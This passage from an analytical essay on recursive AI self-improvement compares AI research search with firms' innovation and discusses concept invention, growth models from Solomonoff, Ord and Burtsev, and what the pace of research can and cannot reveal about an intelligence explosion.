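Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, explain why this might not happen by itself. They distinguish searching within a given set of concepts from inventing a concept that changes what the search can reach. By their definition, a new concept must shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own description, and it must bring some previously unreachable tasks within the search budget.

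A new concept can make a useful change much easier to find. Suppose the change consists of six operations in a row, each chosen from 20 possibilities. There are 64 million such sequences. If someone packages three of the operations as a single new one, the change takes four operations chosen from 21, which leaves 194,481 sequences. Blind search for the same change then takes about 330 times fewer tries.

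A program called DreamCoder already does this on a small scale. It solves programming tasks, turns fragments that recur in its solutions into reusable functions, and uses those functions to solve harder tasks. Cao and Yang think current AI systems can't yet invent concepts independently in more general settings. They also think a system would have trouble recognizing a good concept, because its value may appear only after many uses. A keep-if-better loop would discard such a concept if it didn't improve results on the first test.

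Their paper dates from July 2026, and AI has continued to advance quickly. Genewein and colleagues list recent results by AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a faster method of multiplying matrices. These results make it harder to believe that AI can only make small variations on familiar designs. However, checking a proof or a multiplication method takes far less computation than evaluating a new way of training a large model.

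There is less evidence about AI systems redesigning AI systems. Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent in charge of AIDE²'s rewriting and found no measurable benefit, but the agent's model weights were fixed, so the test can't show what a more capable model would do. EURISKO's search improved after Lenat gave it a better language for describing heuristics. Lenat designed that language himself, but an AI system that could design such languages would be smoothing its own landscape.

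### How an AI system searches differently from a firm

Software has one clear advantage over a firm because it can be copied exactly, whereas small errors can ruin a firm's imitation of a successful rival. Yudkowsky makes the related point in the MIRI reply that each new person has to learn everything from the beginning, while an AI system could copy what another already knows.

Copying AI researchers also lets them run many trials in parallel. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks. If one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement, going from 100 attempts to 1,800 raises the chance of finding at least one improvement from about 10% to 83%.

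Adding researchers can offset diminishing returns but helps much less with crossing a wide valley. For a design with 100 two-state parts, extending a blind search from three simultaneous changes to four takes about 25 times as many trials, so 18 times as many researchers would not be enough to add even one more change. Identical copies also tend to propose similar things, so 18 copies may search less widely than 18 different people.

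Reversing a change is much easier for a program than for a firm. A furniture maker that dismisses its craftsmen may never get them back, and a bad year could bankrupt it. A developer can restore an earlier version of a program exactly, so exploring a worse design takes only the time and money needed for the trials. Many self-improvement loops still reject any change that lowers performance, but only because someone wrote that rule, and changing it is easier than persuading a firm's owners to accept a loss.

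The time needed to evaluate a change varies more. Ord notes in the Forethought paper that redesigning the code around a model can take seconds, while improving the model's initial training takes months and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. The changes that are quickest to test account for a small part of what makes an AI system capable. For the slowest ones, an AI developer is much like a firm that can run only a few experiments.

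Genewein and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to produce fast, reliable scores for general ability above human level. Without such scores, even a search with excellent proposals and plenty of computing power could fail to identify the better design.

### A cap or a delay

A local peak would put a cap on improvement, while longer searches would only delay it. The difference is large in models of self-improvement. In one common model, capability A grows at the rate

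dA/dt = kA^r

If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, but the curve could describe a period of explosive growth before some limit takes effect.

Ord objects that improvement comes in rounds, each taking what he calls a generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. It could still grow faster than exponentially.

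He illustrates why generation time matters with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The model assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of research. But on a fully random landscape, each success roughly doubles the number of trials needed for the next one.

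The following table adds this effect to Solomonoff's model, assuming that research time grows in proportion to the number of trials. Ord doesn't consider this combination.

| Trials needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first three doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 7.5 years |
| 2 times as many | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
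| 4 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2,046 years |

When the number of trials doubles each round, the researchers' greater speed offsets the harder search, and growth is steadily exponential, even though each round depends entirely on the success of the one before. If the number grows more slowly than that, the explosion still happens but takes longer. Only a local peak that the researchers never escape would stop growth completely.

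A minimum generation time has a milder effect. If the number of trials stays the same but no round can take less than three months, ten doublings take 5.25 years instead of four. After that, speed grows 16-fold every year, which most people would probably still call an explosion.

Ord separately discusses caps on an intelligence explosion, some of which would apply to any system, such as the limits of physics or of silicon chips. Others would come from the AI that began the process, so two explosions could end at different levels. That resembles Levinthal's result that an organization's founding form limits which peaks it can reach. Ord also doubts that an agent could improve without limit by redesigning the code around its model if the model itself doesn't change.

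Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a period of rapid improvement could begin and end. It depends on a single ratio:

R = χa / σ

Here, a measures how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. When R = 2, a small gain can at most double in each cycle, however much research effort a laboratory adds.

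In the basic version, capability can't pass a ceiling set by the current research paradigm. As capability approaches the ceiling, σ rises without limit and R falls towards zero. A scientific breakthrough can raise the ceiling and start another period of rapid growth. The paradigm behaves like a hill in a rugged landscape and the breakthrough like a long jump to a higher one. But Burtsev doesn't derive the ceiling from interactions between parts, so a smooth landscape with a single peak could produce the same curve.

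The scenarios show that a ceiling determines little about speed. Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence at 80%. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without any feedback from AI to AI research, and less than six months with the strongest feedback considered, even though the ceiling is the same. These times are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

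Anyone who believes in a low local peak would therefore have to show where it is. Ord proves that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, measurements of growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The same problem arises while a search is still climbing, because you can't tell how high the hill is from the scores of nearby designs.

### What the speed of research can show

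Genewein and colleagues write that AI already speeds up parts of AI research, such as coding. How far this will go is unclear to them, because the dynamics of self-improvement are poorly understood and the process could fizzle out quickly. In the Forethought paper, Ord suggests that requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times may be good policy.

Even with such reports, the pace of progress would be hard to interpret. If AI makes researchers twice as productive but the next improvement takes twice as much work, progress continues at its old pace, as in the third row of the table. Without AI, it would have slowed.

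The pace of progress doesn't measure ruggedness either. A steady rate could come from a smooth landscape with diminishing returns, a rugged one where researchers escape local peaks by making larger changes, or a shortage of computing power. Burtsev similarly argues that self-amplifying growth can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and that rapid progress can occur without it.
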